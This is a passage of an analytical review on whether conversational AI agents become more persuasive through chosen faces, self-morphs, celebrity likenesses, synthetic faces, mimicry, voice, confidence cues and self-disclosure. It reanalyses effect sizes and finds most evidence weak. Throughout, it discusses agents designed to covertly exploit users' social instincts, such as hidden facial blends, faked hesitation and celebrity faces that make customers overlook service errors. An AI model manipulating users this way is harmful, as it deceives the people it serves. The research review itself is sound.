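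The 20-point swing came from only a few people. If each group had 80 members and nine in ten of them chose one of the two men, about eight more people supported Bush in one group than in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the swing runs from about −9 to 49 points, so chance alone could easily account for it. An analysis that takes people's party loyalties into account can be more precise than this one. The article also notes that the unaltered group matched Bush's real two-point victory, but this was luck, because with 80 people the margin of error on that lead is about 21 points either way.

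The 2008 paper is more cautious. It reports 178 participants in this experiment, no group with unaltered photographs, and no overall effect for familiar candidates. Readers of the news coverage could easily have missed the change. The news article said the effect was strongest for voters who were unfamiliar with the candidates or weakly attached to a party, but also that the likeness was enough to win their votes. ZME Science's headline, *Voters more likely to choose candidates who share their looks*, doesn't limit the effect to those voters.

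Other accounts of the experiments also give higher numbers of participants than the paper does. The news article reports about 600 people across the three experiments, and an online summary by Bailenson and colleagues reports over 1,000 voters. The paper's analyses cover the 521 people who finished (73, 178 and 270 in the three experiments). The larger figures may include people who gave a photograph and then dropped out, but their opinions could not have contributed to the results.

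Good Authority makes two further objections to the political conclusion. First, voters know the least about candidates in minor races, but they often don't know what those candidates look like either, and ballots seldom include photographs. Second, both campaigns could send out morphed photographs, and the commentator guesses that the effects would then cancel out. Neither objection applies well to conversational agents, because an embodied agent's face is on the screen throughout the conversation and a customer usually talks to one company's agent at a time.

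### Music teachers and therapists

Peer, Samat and Acquisti (2018), in *Can Digital Face-Morphs Influence Attitudes and Online Behaviors?*, tested a commercial use of face-morphs. People often find openly targeted advertisements creepy and may avoid them. An advertiser might get round this by blending the customer's own face into the one pictured, where the customer would not recognise it. Earlier research had found that people were more willing to buy from someone they considered trustworthy or attractive, so self-morphs should sell more if they seemed more trustworthy or attractive.

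The researchers first needed photographs, so they asked about 10,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, for a link to their Facebook profile. Only 41% gave one, and 20% had usable public pictures, which is about 2,000 people if the 20% refers to everyone asked, or about 820 if it refers only to those who gave a link. An outside advertiser in 2018 could therefore have morphed the faces of at most a fifth of this group. A video-call service or a maker of smart glasses would not have this difficulty, because its users already point a camera at themselves or could be asked for a selfie. Blending the faces is quick and cheap in either case, and Bailenson had already estimated 15 minutes and $20 per picture in 2008.

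In the first study, 188 men imagined wanting to learn an instrument and finding two private teachers online with similar experience and rates. One teacher's photograph was a self-morph, which blended the participant's Facebook picture with a randomly selected stock photograph. The other was a control morph, which blended another participant's picture with a stock photograph. 49% of the men said they would hire the teacher shown in the self-morph, and 51% chose the control. They rated the self-morph slightly lower for trustworthiness (5.01 against 5.07). They rated it somewhat higher for knowledge, but the p-value was 0.09 and this was one of several ratings.

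The second study tested disclosure, which matters because an agent could use personal information to choose its next argument. Peer and colleagues showed 310 women a therapist whose face was either a self-morph or a control morph, then measured how much sensitive personal information they were willing to admit. Scores averaged 2.91 with the self-morph and 3.08 with the control, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one predicted (p = 0.35). Trust ratings were almost identical.

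After two failures, the researchers tested whether they could reproduce the basic trust effect. They brought 495 men and women into a laboratory, took high-quality photographs of them and presented the experiment as a "study on images". The average trust rating was 4.59 for self-morphs and 4.46 for control morphs (d = 0.11, p = 0.23). The largest difference was in how much participants liked the face (d = 0.18, p = 0.05). All the ratings were more favourable for the self-morph. A very small real effect would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because someone who happens to like a face will tend to rate it well on everything.

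### Comparing the two results

To see whether Peer and colleagues' laboratory study was large enough to rule out the effect that Bailenson and colleagues had claimed, we need both results on the same scale. Partial eta-squared, written η², converts to d for two groups of equal size as follows:

d = 2 × √(η² / (1 − η²)) = 2 × √(0.04 / 0.96) ≈ 0.41

The laboratory study had two groups of about equal size, so the standard error of d is about 2 / √495 = 0.09. The 95% confidence interval for trust is therefore 0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or about −0.07 to 0.29, which is well below the claimed effect of 0.41. If the true effect had been that large, a study of this size would have detected it more than 99 times in 100.

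The same method gives rough intervals for the other results. For the pooled figure, it treats the 343 people in Experiments 1 and 3 as two equal groups.

| Result | People | Outcome | d | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bailenson and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 73 | Preference between two candidates | 0.69 | 0.2 to 1.2 |
| Bailenson and colleagues, pooled | about 343 | Evaluation of unfamiliar candidates | 0.41 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
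| Peer and colleagues, second study | 310 | Trust in a therapist | −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.19 |
| Peer and colleagues, laboratory study | 495 | Trust in a face | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The intervals for the pooled result and the laboratory study overlap between 0.2 and 0.29. The true effect could be about that size, if chance made one estimate somewhat too high and the other somewhat too low.

The comparison is also less exact than the table suggests, chiefly because of the difference scores. Suppose that resemblance adds an amount δ to a person's rating of a candidate. In Experiment 1, people who resembled Davis rated him δ higher, which raised their Davis-minus-Crist score by δ. People who resembled Crist rated Crist δ higher, which lowered their score by δ. The gap between the groups is then 2δ, so the observed gap of 0.97 means that δ is about 0.49. Ratings of each candidate had a standard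 deviation of 1, so the effect of resemblance on a single face was about d = 0.49, although the difference score gives 0.69. (The difference score doubles the gap, but it also has a standard deviation about 1.41 times as large if a person's two ratings are unrelated, and 2 / 1.41 is 1.41.)

Peer and colleagues' laboratory figure is for single faces. If the pooled figure of 0.41 came entirely from difference scores, the matching single-face effect would be 0.41 / 1.41, or 0.29, which is right at the upper end of the laboratory study's interval. The true correction is probably smaller, since Experiment 3 involved eight politicians rather than a single pair. Partial eta-squared can also exaggerate the effect, because it leaves out the variation that party and other factors explain and so measures the effect against a narrower spread of opinion.

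Hiring a teacher is a closer match to voting, because in both cases people choose between two faces. If resemblance shifted the ratings of a face by d = 0.41 and people picked whichever face they rated higher, about 61% of the men should have hired the self-morph. With the corrected figure of 0.29, it should have been about 58%. In fact 49% did, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 56%. So the hiring result counts against the Stanford figure even after the correction, though only narrowly, and a hypothetical choice of music teacher is not the same as a real vote. (The Stanford participants did not cast real votes for the morphed candidates either.)

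### Why the results might conflict

The simplest explanation is sample size. Experiment 1 was small and found a large effect, Experiment 2 was larger and found a doubtful one, and the largest study found almost no effect. We would expect this pattern if the true effect is close to zero and journals prefer positive results. The original trust game has the same weakness. Scienceverse's *Kinship and Prosocial Behaviour Postregistration* reanalysed DeBruine's 2002 data and found a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.98 for the difference in trusting moves, which barely excludes zero.

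Flexible analysis could have further raised the risk of a false positive. The pilot's result depended on the participant's sex, Experiment 2's on party loyalty and Experiment 3's on how familiar the politician was. Each of these is reasonable by itself, but researchers who look for an effect in several subgroups have several chances of finding one by accident. With three independent tests and no real effect, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. There is no sign that Bailenson and colleagues did anything unusual for the time. The familiarity result is the most convincing of the three because it fits both Experiment 1 and common sense, but familiarity cannot explain the conflict with Peer and colleagues' results, because the teachers and therapists were strangers too.

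Poor photographs might explain why the first two of Peer and colleagues' studies failed. People choose flattering Facebook pictures, taken at odd angles and in bad light, and a morph made from one may not look much like the person. Participants did not rate self-morphs as more similar to themselves than control morphs, so the likeness could have been too weak to work. However, laboratory photographs did not help much, and the self-morphs made from them did not seem more similar either. Outside judges thought Giang and colleagues' self-morphs looked more closely related to the participants than real relatives did, but these morphs also failed to increase trust, so a better likeness is apparently not enough.

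The participants' sex is a less promising explanation. The hiring study tested only men, the therapist study only women and the laboratory study both, and none found a clear effect. Equal and opposite effects in men and women would cancel out in the laboratory study, but they would have shown up in the single-sex studies unless they were small.

The choice of outcome is harder to dismiss. A voter who knows nothing about two candidates has little to go on except their faces, and so did the participants DeBruine asked to choose between near-copies of one face. The music students also had little else to go on, since the teachers had similar experience and rates. But the two teachers' photographs were made from different stock pictures, so one might have had a nicer smile. Such differences add noise that can hide a small effect. They would also be present in any real market, where customers compare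 products that differ in many ways.

Peer and colleagues listed most of these possibilities, along with the morphing procedure, and concluded that the published effects may depend heavily on experimental conditions and may not be robust. They left open whether companies, with more money and stronger incentives, could find a version that works, which is a fair worry. If the true effect were d = 0.1, a randomly chosen person who saw a self-morph would give a higher rating than one who saw a control morph about 53% of the time. No single customer would be much affected, but a company with millions of customers might profit from the difference and would have enough data to measure it.

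The evidence therefore does not rule out a small effect on first impressions, probably with a d below 0.3, but it does not support the claim that a hidden likeness can reliably win votes, attract customers or get people to confide. For resembling faces, the only positive results for premise 4 are on stated preferences for unfamiliar politicians, and they did not carry over to hiring or disclosure.

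### Research since 2018

No one appears to have published a direct replication of either team's experiments since 2018. In one of the closest studies, a master's thesis titled *Facial similarity and vote attribution*, Padovan (2024) showed 566 people sets of three computer-generated faces, one labelled as a voter and two as candidates. Participants estimated how likely the voter was to have chosen each candidate. Their estimates were slightly higher for the candidate who looked like the voter, but only when the faces were male. So people seem to think that others vote for candidates who resemble them, or at least use resemblance when they have no other clue. The study did not use participants' own faces or test whether resemblance changes anyone's vote.

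In 2023, *A Face to Love or Trust* reported a small experiment in which people ranked faces, some containing their own features. People ranked the image containing their own features above its average rank in six of ten possible cases, and below it in three. According to the paper, these data are not enough to generalise from.

A new experiment would need about 1,570 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1. That is more than six times as many people in total as Peer and colleagues tested in their laboratory. The researchers would also need to choose one outcome and one analysis before collecting the data, so that they could not substitute a result in an unexpected subgroup for the effect they set out to find.

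## What happens when a conversational agent is given a chosen face

Apart from the speed dates, the tests so far used still pictures. An embodied agent moves its face, talks and gives advice, so the user soon has more to judge it by than its looks. That could weaken the effect of the face, but the effect could also be stronger because the face stays in view while the agent makes its case.

A designer might choose a face because it resembles the user or someone the user knows, belongs to a celebrity, or looks trustworthy to people in general. In the last case, the face is usually synthetic, meaning that software generated it and it belongs to no real person. These choices rely on different psychology and need different data.

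| Chosen face | Data about the user | Other material | What the user can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the user | A photograph or a view through the camera | A second face for the blend | Often nothing, if the likeness is slight |
| Resembles an acquaintance | Whom the user knows and trusts | Photographs of that person, and recordings if the voice is to match | Whose face it is |
| Celebrity | None, or the user's tastes | Public pictures and recordings | Whose face it is |
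| Synthetic and generally trusted | None | Strangers' ratings of many faces | That there is a face, but not why the company chose it |

The acquaintance's face is the hardest to obtain, because the company must know about the user's relationships and have pictures of a second person. The last face in the table involves no tailoring, because every user can see the same one. The user has to recognise an acquaintance or a celebrity for the face to have any effect, so a company could hide why it chose the face but not whom it resembles. Only the self-morph depends on a likeness that the user doesn't notice.

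### Agents that resemble their users

*Effects of facial similarity on user responses to embodied agents* (2010), by van Vugt and colleagues, tested hidden facial likeness in agents that assisted people with a task. Each of 64 undergraduates worked with two agents, one with a face designed to be somewhat similar to the student's own and one with a dissimilar face. Some students got helpful agents and others got unhelpful ones. The students did not consciously detect the likeness, but when the agents were helpful, they felt more involved with the one that looked like them. When the agents were unhelpful, men responded worse to the similar-looking one.

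People can feel involved with an agent without doing what it recommends, so even the favourable result does not establish premise 4, that the effect changes decisions. The unfavourable result comes from very few people. If the researchers divided the students evenly and half were men, only about 16 men used the unhelpful agents. It is also a subgroup result, like several in the voting experiments, and such results often arise by chance.

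If the backfire is real, exploiting people with a look-alike agent would be risky. A customer who noticed that the agent had sold her something useless might resent it more for looking like her. A shop that sells to her only once could ignore that risk, but a company whose assistant she uses every day could not.

An earlier experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. Users rated agents that resembled them as more persuasive than other agents. But when users had created the agents themselves, they changed their choices *less* after talking to the ones that resembled them. People who design an agent to look like themselves know about the resemblance, so this result applies better to a student who picks a look-alike tutor than to a customer whose face a shop has secretly blended into its agent's. A follow-up study found that users' self-esteem also affected how they dealt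 with such agents, which is compatible with the idea that people trust look-alikes because they think well of themselves.

To hide a likeness, a designer has to make it strong enough to have an effect but weak enough to escape recognition. In *MITHOS*, Chehayeb, Bhuvaneshwara and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier experiment of theirs that suggests such a middle range may exist. They altered particular facial features to make avatars that resembled a participant to different degrees. People could perceive an avatar as similar without an exact match, but they explicitly identified with it only when the likeness was right. The researchers were developing a system that trains teachers to handle classroom conflict, in which an avatar replays the teacher's own behaviour. The system does not try to persuade the teacher, so the experiment provides evidence about recognition but not about influence.

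A more recent study, *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality* (Lim, Schmälzle and Bente, 2024), examined "similarity-matching" with a GPT-4 health coach that talked with people in virtual reality. The researchers matched the coach to participants by gender and did not blend participants' faces into the coach's. They made a male and a female coach for each of three racial groups, and participants met a coach of their own gender, a coach of the other gender or a text chatbot with no body.

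Matching the coach's gender to the participant's did not have the predicted benefits. Women liked the coaches more than men did, whatever the coach's gender. Participants tended to look longer at a coach of the opposite gender, and this tendency was stronger among men. The researchers also offered participants a choice of snacks. Healthy choices were more common with opposite-gender coaches, but the difference was not statistically significant.

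With only 60 participants, the study could not have settled the matter. It had 19 people with a matched coach and 21 with an unmatched one. Using the method from the first section, the difference that groups of this size would detect 80% of the time is about:

d = 2.8 × √(1/19 + 1/21) ≈ 0.89

That is larger than any effect of resemblance in the experiments on voters, teachers and therapists. Lim and colleagues conclude that embodiment is a crucial factor in AI's influence on behaviour, but they found that people felt more present with the embodied coach than with the chatbot. Feeling that someone is in the room may or may not change which snack people choose.

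No published experiment appears to have given a language-model agent a face blended with the user's own and then measured what the user chose. The case that a hidden resemblance influences users therefore still depends on the photograph studies and a 2010 study of 64 students.

### Familiar and famous faces

A face the user recognises carries information about its owner. If an agent looks like a doctor who has treated you well, you have some reason to expect good advice, but it is a bad reason if the doctor has no connection to the agent.

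Yang, Guo and Mousas (2026), in *Exploring Familiarity and Knowledgeability in Conversational Virtual Agents*, tested a familiar face in virtual reality. According to Purdue Polytechnic's *Polytechnic researchers find ‘familiar’ AI-powered virtual agents trusted more*, participants talked with two AI agents that had the same knowledge of game development. One looked and sounded like a professor they knew, Robert Howard, and the other looked generic. Participants rated the familiar agent as more knowledgeable, trustworthy and likeable.

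Howard works in game development, so participants had reason to think he knew the subject. Testing an agent modelled on a familiar person without that expertise, such as a neighbour, would separate the effect of familiarity from that of his reputation. Howard may also have a more appealing face and voice than the generic agent. Ratings from people who had never met him would test that, as DeBruine's comparison group did for the faces in the trust game. The release reports how participants rated the agents, but not whether they followed the familiar agent's advice more often.

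Siqi Guo, one of the researchers, says in the release that a few distinctive features, such as thick black glasses, a beret or a characteristic hairstyle, were especially effective at making an agent seem familiar. A cloned voice was effective too. She describes participants using these cues to recognise *themselves*, so she may have been thinking of related work with agents modelled on their users. Either way, the cues she lists are conspicuous, so they would not help a designer who wanted the likeness to go unnoticed.

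Millions of people recognize a celebrity's face, so a company can use one without data about any individual customer. Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2023) made a digital Hugh Jackman that worked as a customer-service agent. The more users perceived the agent as a celebrity, the more they credited it with ability, benevolence and integrity, which psychologists commonly treat as the components of trust. In their later journal article, *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (2026), the researchers point out that a celebrity's likeness does not improve the capabilities of the AI or the employee behind it. Users who credit the agent with more ability because of its likeness are therefore mistaken, unless the company gives its celebrity agents better software.

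Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, a summary of the project, also reports that service errors were less likely to affect users' satisfaction when the agent looked like a celebrity. This finding is the most relevant to premise 5, that the change benefits someone else and harms the person. A customer who forgives a wrong refund because the agent looks like Hugh Jackman is worse off than one who complains. The summary also mentions ethical concerns about manipulating users.

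A larger experiment tested whether fame changes what people choose. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainable shopping with one of five agents, or with none. Four had synthetic voices and animated faces that looked like the actor Emma Watson, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, an unnamed woman and a beluga whale. The fifth was a text chatbot. All five agents had the same environmental facts. Before and after a conversation of at least five minutes, participants chose between equally priced conventional and less-packaged versions of fruit, shampoo, snacks and soap.

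Everyone chose more sustainable products the second time, including people who had no conversation. The researchers therefore compared each of the other groups with the no-conversation group, adjusting for participants' first choices and personal characteristics.

| Agent | Extra sustainable choices out of four, compared with no conversation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg | 0.61 | 0.34 to 0.88 |
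| Beluga whale | 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.76 |
| Emma Watson | 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Unnamed woman | 0.40 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.28 |

The four agents with faces did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.50). Emma Watson's advantage over the unnamed woman was 0.08 of a choice (rough 95% interval −0.2 to 0.3), so there is no sign of a celebrity effect here, though a modest one could exist. Participants also knew from the start that the famous figures were AI simulations and that the real people had not endorsed them. A company that didn't tell customers this might get more from a famous face, but it would then be deceiving them in a much more ordinary way.

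Two experiments, with 81 and 199 students respectively, tested a chatbot that helps young people decide how to vote. Neither giving the chatbot a face nor making that face a well-known one improved users' opinions of the tool or changed their behaviour. However, students in the second experiment found unknown faces eerier than well-known ones.

The best evidence that appearance matters at all comes from comparing the unnamed woman with the text chatbot. Both had the same facts, neutral identity and short turns, yet people who talked with the woman made 0.40 more sustainable choices (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about ten percentage points per choice. But she also had a voice, and participants spoke to her instead of typing. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn say that their design does not separate these components. A third version with the voice but no picture would have shown what the face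 added.

The outcome was also easy to influence, because the products cost the same and no one paid for or received anything. When the researchers asked about donating part of a bonus to a climate cause or sharing climate information, none of the agents made a detectable difference.

### Synthetic faces that strangers trust

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in 2022 that people could not reliably tell synthetic faces from photographs of real ones, and rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy. The synthetic faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is a pair of neural networks that improve by competing with each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image.

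Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes later experiments on faces of each type by a team including both researchers. In the first experiment, 169 people judged whether each of 96 faces was real. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, new participants rated 96 faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7.

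| Type of face | Average trust rating |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 4.03 |
| GAN | 4.36 |
| Diffusion model | 4.70 |

The gap between real and diffusion faces is 0.67 points, about a ninth of the scale's range. Participants trusted diffusion faces most, even though they found them less realistic than GAN faces. Alexis McGuire, who led the study, suggests that people judge realism and trustworthiness by different psychological mechanisms. If she is right, making faces easier to recognise as AI-generated would not necessarily make people trust them less.

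The study doesn't identify what makes the synthetic faces seem trustworthy. They may be more average than real ones, since generators learn from very large collections of photographs and tend to reproduce what is common in them. That would make them more attractive, and so probably more trusted. A slight smile or softer lighting could have a similar effect. To test these explanations, researchers would have to match real and synthetic faces on these features before comparing them.

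A preference that strangers share is more useful to a company than one that differs from person to person, because the company needs no photograph of the customer and can test a face once and then show it to everybody. But these averages exaggerate what synthetic faces add, because they include real faces of every kind, and a company can already choose an unusually trustworthy-looking model or actor for its advertising. The generator mainly saves money, since it can produce thousands of faces for strangers to rate without the company having to pay a model or actor.

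McGuire worries mainly about fraud, in which the victim thinks the face belongs to a person. People using an assistant normally know that it is software. They may still warm to its face, but they have less reason to take an honest look as a sign of an honest character. We can't infer from ratings of isolated pictures how much they would trust the assistant knowing that it is software, or after it had given them a few bad answers.

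### Faces that are almost human

Making a face more human may also put people off. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until they look almost human. At that point, he thought, people find them eerie, and liking drops sharply before recovering at full realism. Mori called this dip the uncanny valley. It would be a problem for anyone trying to win trust with a realistic talking face.

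*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) reviewed 53 studies that measured both the uncanny valley and trust. Many reported that eeriness reduced trust, while others found no significant effect. Most used static images or imaginary situations, and most asked people how much they trusted the agent instead of observing whether they relied on it. Research on resembling faces has the same two weaknesses.

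The uncanny valley is well known but hard to demonstrate. To show a dip, researchers need faces at several points between artificial and human. Methodologists ask for at least three or five, with independent ratings of how human each one looks. A study that compares one cartoon with one realistic face cannot show whether responses dip between them or follow a straight line. Researchers also have to rule out other causes of discomfort, such as signs of illness or death, which Mori's examples of corpses and zombies did not. Alipour and colleagues note that several studies failed to produce the effect, so those studies cannot show how it affects trust.

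Designers can avoid much of the risk by not aiming for realism. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn gave their agents a stylised, animated look for this reason, and the least human of them, a whale, did at least as well as the others. It was the only agent that clearly improved participants' general environmental attitudes compared with no conversation, and it also did better on this measure than Emma Watson and the unnamed woman. The whale spoke in the first person about the damage to its home, so what it said may explain the result. Still, its success suggests that an agent probably doesn't have to look like family to be persuasive.

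### Liking an agent and doing what it recommends

Most of the positive results for chosen faces are ratings, but premise 4 also requires that liking an agent leads people to act on its advice.

Sidney Scott-Sharoni tested that step in her doctoral research, using agents with voices but no faces. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025) summarises four studies comparing a humanlike voice agent with a robotic one. In the first, participants answered trivia questions, heard the agent's answer and could then change their own. Those who perceived the agent as more humanlike liked it more but changed their answers less. The second study used moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged you. Participants again preferred the humanlike agent but conformed more to the robotic one, whether or not the agent's own judgements were moral.

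The third study used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both betray. People who played with the humanlike agent cooperated less as the game went on, and retaliated against it even when this lowered their own score. Cooperation with the robotic agent stayed steady. The fourth study used a simulated self-driving car. Participants consistently preferred the humanlike agent, but whether they complied depended on the agent, the driving style and the situation.

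Georgia Tech's news article about the work, *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend*, reports that humanlike AI was less effective at influencing behaviour "across all experiments", but the abstract describes a more mixed result for the car. Unlike the second study, the first relates people's conformity to their own impressions of the agent. This is a weakness because people who are hard to influence might also differ in how human they find an agent.

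Scott-Sharoni's explanation involves automation bias, the tendency to treat machines as more objective than people. A robotic voice may remind people of a calculator, which they don't expect to have opinions. A humanlike voice encourages them to treat the agent as they would a person, whom they are more willing to doubt or argue with. If this is correct, a company that wanted people to obey its agent would do better to make it impersonal, at least for questions with factual answers. She did not test choices that depend more on taste, such as buying a coat.

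Experiments with visible agents have found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Parmar, Ólafsson and colleagues varied the animation, voice and drawing style of an agent that gave brief health counselling (*Navigating the Combinatorics of Virtual Agent Design*, 2020). Natural movement made the agent seem more trustworthy and credible, but the agent was most persuasive when it moved least, possibly because movement distracted people from the message. In a 2019 experiment that Alipour and colleagues describe, people reported more trust in an agent when it seemed more human, but they decided whether to use its advice based on how good the advice was.

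In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people got advice from panels of AI advisers on several tasks, including predictions about income and dating. They relied about equally on panels that looked humanlike and panels that looked like standard AI, and their decisions were equally accurate with both. The evidence on robots is also mixed. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites one study in which people complied more with a robot security guard when they saw it as more humanlike, and several others in which varying a robot's humanlikeness had no significant effect on compliance.

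In the shopping experiment, the agents with faces and voices did change choices, so these experiments do not rule out an effect of appearance on behaviour. However, the ratings did not predict which agent would be effective. The Greta Thunberg agent had the largest effect on product choice, yet almost none of its advantage over the chatbot was statistically associated with how credible people found it, compared with about a quarter for the whale. Apparently, people can like an agent without doing what it asks, and an agent can change their choices even if they don't find it more credible. A finding that people trust a face more is therefore weak evidence about what they will buy.

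Part of the gap may come from the tasks researchers set. A participant rating two new agents has little but their faces to go on, like the voters who knew nothing about two candidates, but one answering a trivia question can use what she knows.

A company can also profit from an agent's pleasant face even if people reject all of the agent's advice, provided the face keeps them subscribed or talking for longer. Longer conversations also give the agent more chances to find a persuasive argument. Very few of these experiments lasted beyond a single session. In the shopping experiment, 287 people returned after about two months, and only those who had talked to the whale still chose significantly more sustainable products than people who had no agent. Some of them had talked to it again in between, so the first conversation may not fully explain the difference.

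### Faces on current assistants

Faces are now common on commercial assistants. Tom's Guide's *Chatbots and agents like Muse are getting a face* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Dots use avatars to make people more comfortable with the products, and describes Muse as having a friendly face and live video. Seymour, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report that companies are beginning to use highly realistic digital humans for customer service jobs that text chatbots often do.

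In the article, Ariel Hitron, whose company Second Nature sells AI characters for sales training, says that people speak more openly and with more empathy to a more humanlike avatar. He says trainees thank the avatar in more than four out of five practice conversations and apologise to it in a third, although they all know it is software. These are the vendor's own figures, and some of the politeness is part of the exercise, since trainees are supposed to treat the avatar as a customer. Hitron puts more weight on whether an assistant understands the user than on its face, and he argues that companies should label AI clearly and not exploit people's social instincts.

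There appears to be no public evidence that Muse, Copilot or Dots secretly fits its face to individual users, whether by blending in their features or by imitating people they know. Meta's celebrity chatbots of 2023 also used chosen faces, but Meta advertised whose they were. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a company that blended each user's features into its assistant would show every user a different face, and each user would normally see only one.

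## Other preferences an agent could act on

An agent's face is only one of many choices a company can make about how the agent comes across. The agent can also copy a user's gestures, mention a shared birthday, flatter the user, sound confident or ask the user not to leave. Several of these tactics need only the words the user types, not a photograph or camera.

Psychologists first documented most of these preferences between people. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) summarises a series of studies known as the Media Equation as showing that people treat technology as a social actor if it behaves like a person. This is one reason to expect the preferences to carry over to software, but it is a general tendency, and each preference still needs its own test.

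### Imitation

People tend to like someone who subtly copies their posture and gestures, which psychologists call the chameleon effect. In the usual experiment, an actor working for the researcher copies some participants and not others. The actor knows who is in which group and might be a little warmer towards the people they copy.

Bailenson and Yee (2005) avoided that problem in *Digital chameleons* by using software. Participants in virtual reality listened to an embodied agent present an argument. For some, the agent's head repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For others, it replayed equally natural movements recorded from a different participant, which served as a control, like a control morph. Participants found the mimicking agent more persuasive and rated it more favourably. The researchers told The Psychologist, a magazine, that such mimics might become commonplace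 in chat rooms and video games.

Later results are mixed. In *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2007) had pairs of people shake hands through a joystick that recorded and replayed their movements, and secretly gave one member of each pair their own handshake back. Among the people who received their own handshake, men liked their partners less than women did. In 2016 Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton ran two experiments with avatars that copied people's head and body movements. In the first, 50 participants felt more rapport with the avatars that copied them. In the second, which had 40 participants and was preregistered (the analysis was fixed in advance), the researchers found no effect on rapport, trust ratings or behaviour in a maze task designed to measure trust. A study that small could easily miss a modest effect, but the early studies with positive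 results were small too.

An agent could also copy a user's wording. Rick van Baaren and colleagues reported in 2003 that a waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders in their own words. A language model has the user's exact words, so it could do this in every reply without any sensors. This might give it more influence over the user, but that is a conjecture.

### Incidental similarity

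In 2004, Jerry Burger and colleagues told students that they shared a birthday, a first name or a type of fingerprint with someone who then asked them for a favour. These students agreed more often than others did. There was no such increase when students believed the shared feature was common, or when they shared it with someone other than the person asking. This suggests that an unusual coincidence makes people feel briefly connected. The effect is similar to that of facial resemblance, but using it requires no image processing.

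A chatbot has no birthday or fingerprints, so it would have to invent them. The user may well realise this, and then the coincidence means nothing. A company could instead give its agent a name or home town that matches the customer's, since everyone knows that someone chose the agent's name. But the agent would still have no real connection to the customer, and it is only a guess that people would respond to the match anyway and could be exploited through it.

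### Voice

Whether a humanlike voice has more influence than a robotic one is a separate question from whether people favour a voice like their own.

On the first, Scott-Sharoni's experiments, described above, found that people preferred a humanlike voice but often followed a robotic one more. In contrast, a 2024 University of Luxembourg study by Mateusz Dubiel, Anastasia Sergeeva and Luis Leiva concluded that modern synthetic voices directly affect what users choose, according to *Dark Patterned Voices Manipulate Users* in Communications of the ACM. The article gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the study should count against Scott-Sharoni's results.

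KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 people who use voice assistants. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas, who led the research, attributes this to the design and says people who feel comfortable with an assistant stop thinking about the risk. But a survey can't establish that the design is the cause, because people who already like their assistant may, for that reason, find it more humanlike and worry about it less.

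In 2001 Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee had a computer read out book reviews in a voice that sounded either extroverted or introverted. Listeners preferred the voice that matched their own personality, and thought better of the reviews it read. The match was in manner, not in the sound of the voice. Voice-cloning software would let a designer go further and mix a user's own voice into the agent's, as a self-morph does with faces, but it is still conjecture that such a hidden likeness would influence the user. People hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull and often dislike recordings of it, so a blend that other people would recognise might not sound familiar to the user.

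### Confidence and speed of reply

Giving more weight to a person who seems sure is usually sensible, because people who know an answer tend to give it quickly and without hedging. HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked participants to watch humans or AI systems make decisions and judge how confident each one was. Participants judged those that answered quickly or seemed to find the question easy to be more confident, even when this was unjustified.

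A language model's speed is a poor guide to the merits of its answer, because speed depends on the model's size, how busy the servers are and how much hidden working it does first. So this cue meets premise 1, that the preference has no bearing on the merits, more clearly for software than for people. However, the participants judged confidence as onlookers. The article says that companies will probably design their systems to seem more confident, but it reports no test of whether people then accept more wrong answers.

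Slow replies can also impress people. In *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, Bhat and Long (2025) compared six chatbots by having ten conversations with each. They object to the animation that reveals a reply phrase by phrase, arguing that it looks like hesitation and leads users to think the software is deliberating. They overstate the case when they say that the full reply usually exists almost at once, because language models generate text piece by piece and many interfaces simply show it as it arrives. A designer who added a further delay, however, would be faking the slowness.

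In earlier experiments by Bhat, which the paper cites, simulated typing made a system seem more competent and trustworthy. To exploit timing, a designer would therefore need to know whether fast or slow replies work better, and for which questions. An agent could plausibly mislead people this way, but that is still conjecture.

### Reciprocity after self-disclosure

When someone tells us something personal, we tend to answer in kind. Youngme Moon showed in 2000 that people also do this with computers. They revealed more about themselves when the computer first "disclosed" something than when it simply asked. Her program did not need to pretend to be human. Before asking about people's disappointments, for instance, it displayed a message saying that users rarely needed its full processing speed, so it seldom got to use its potential.

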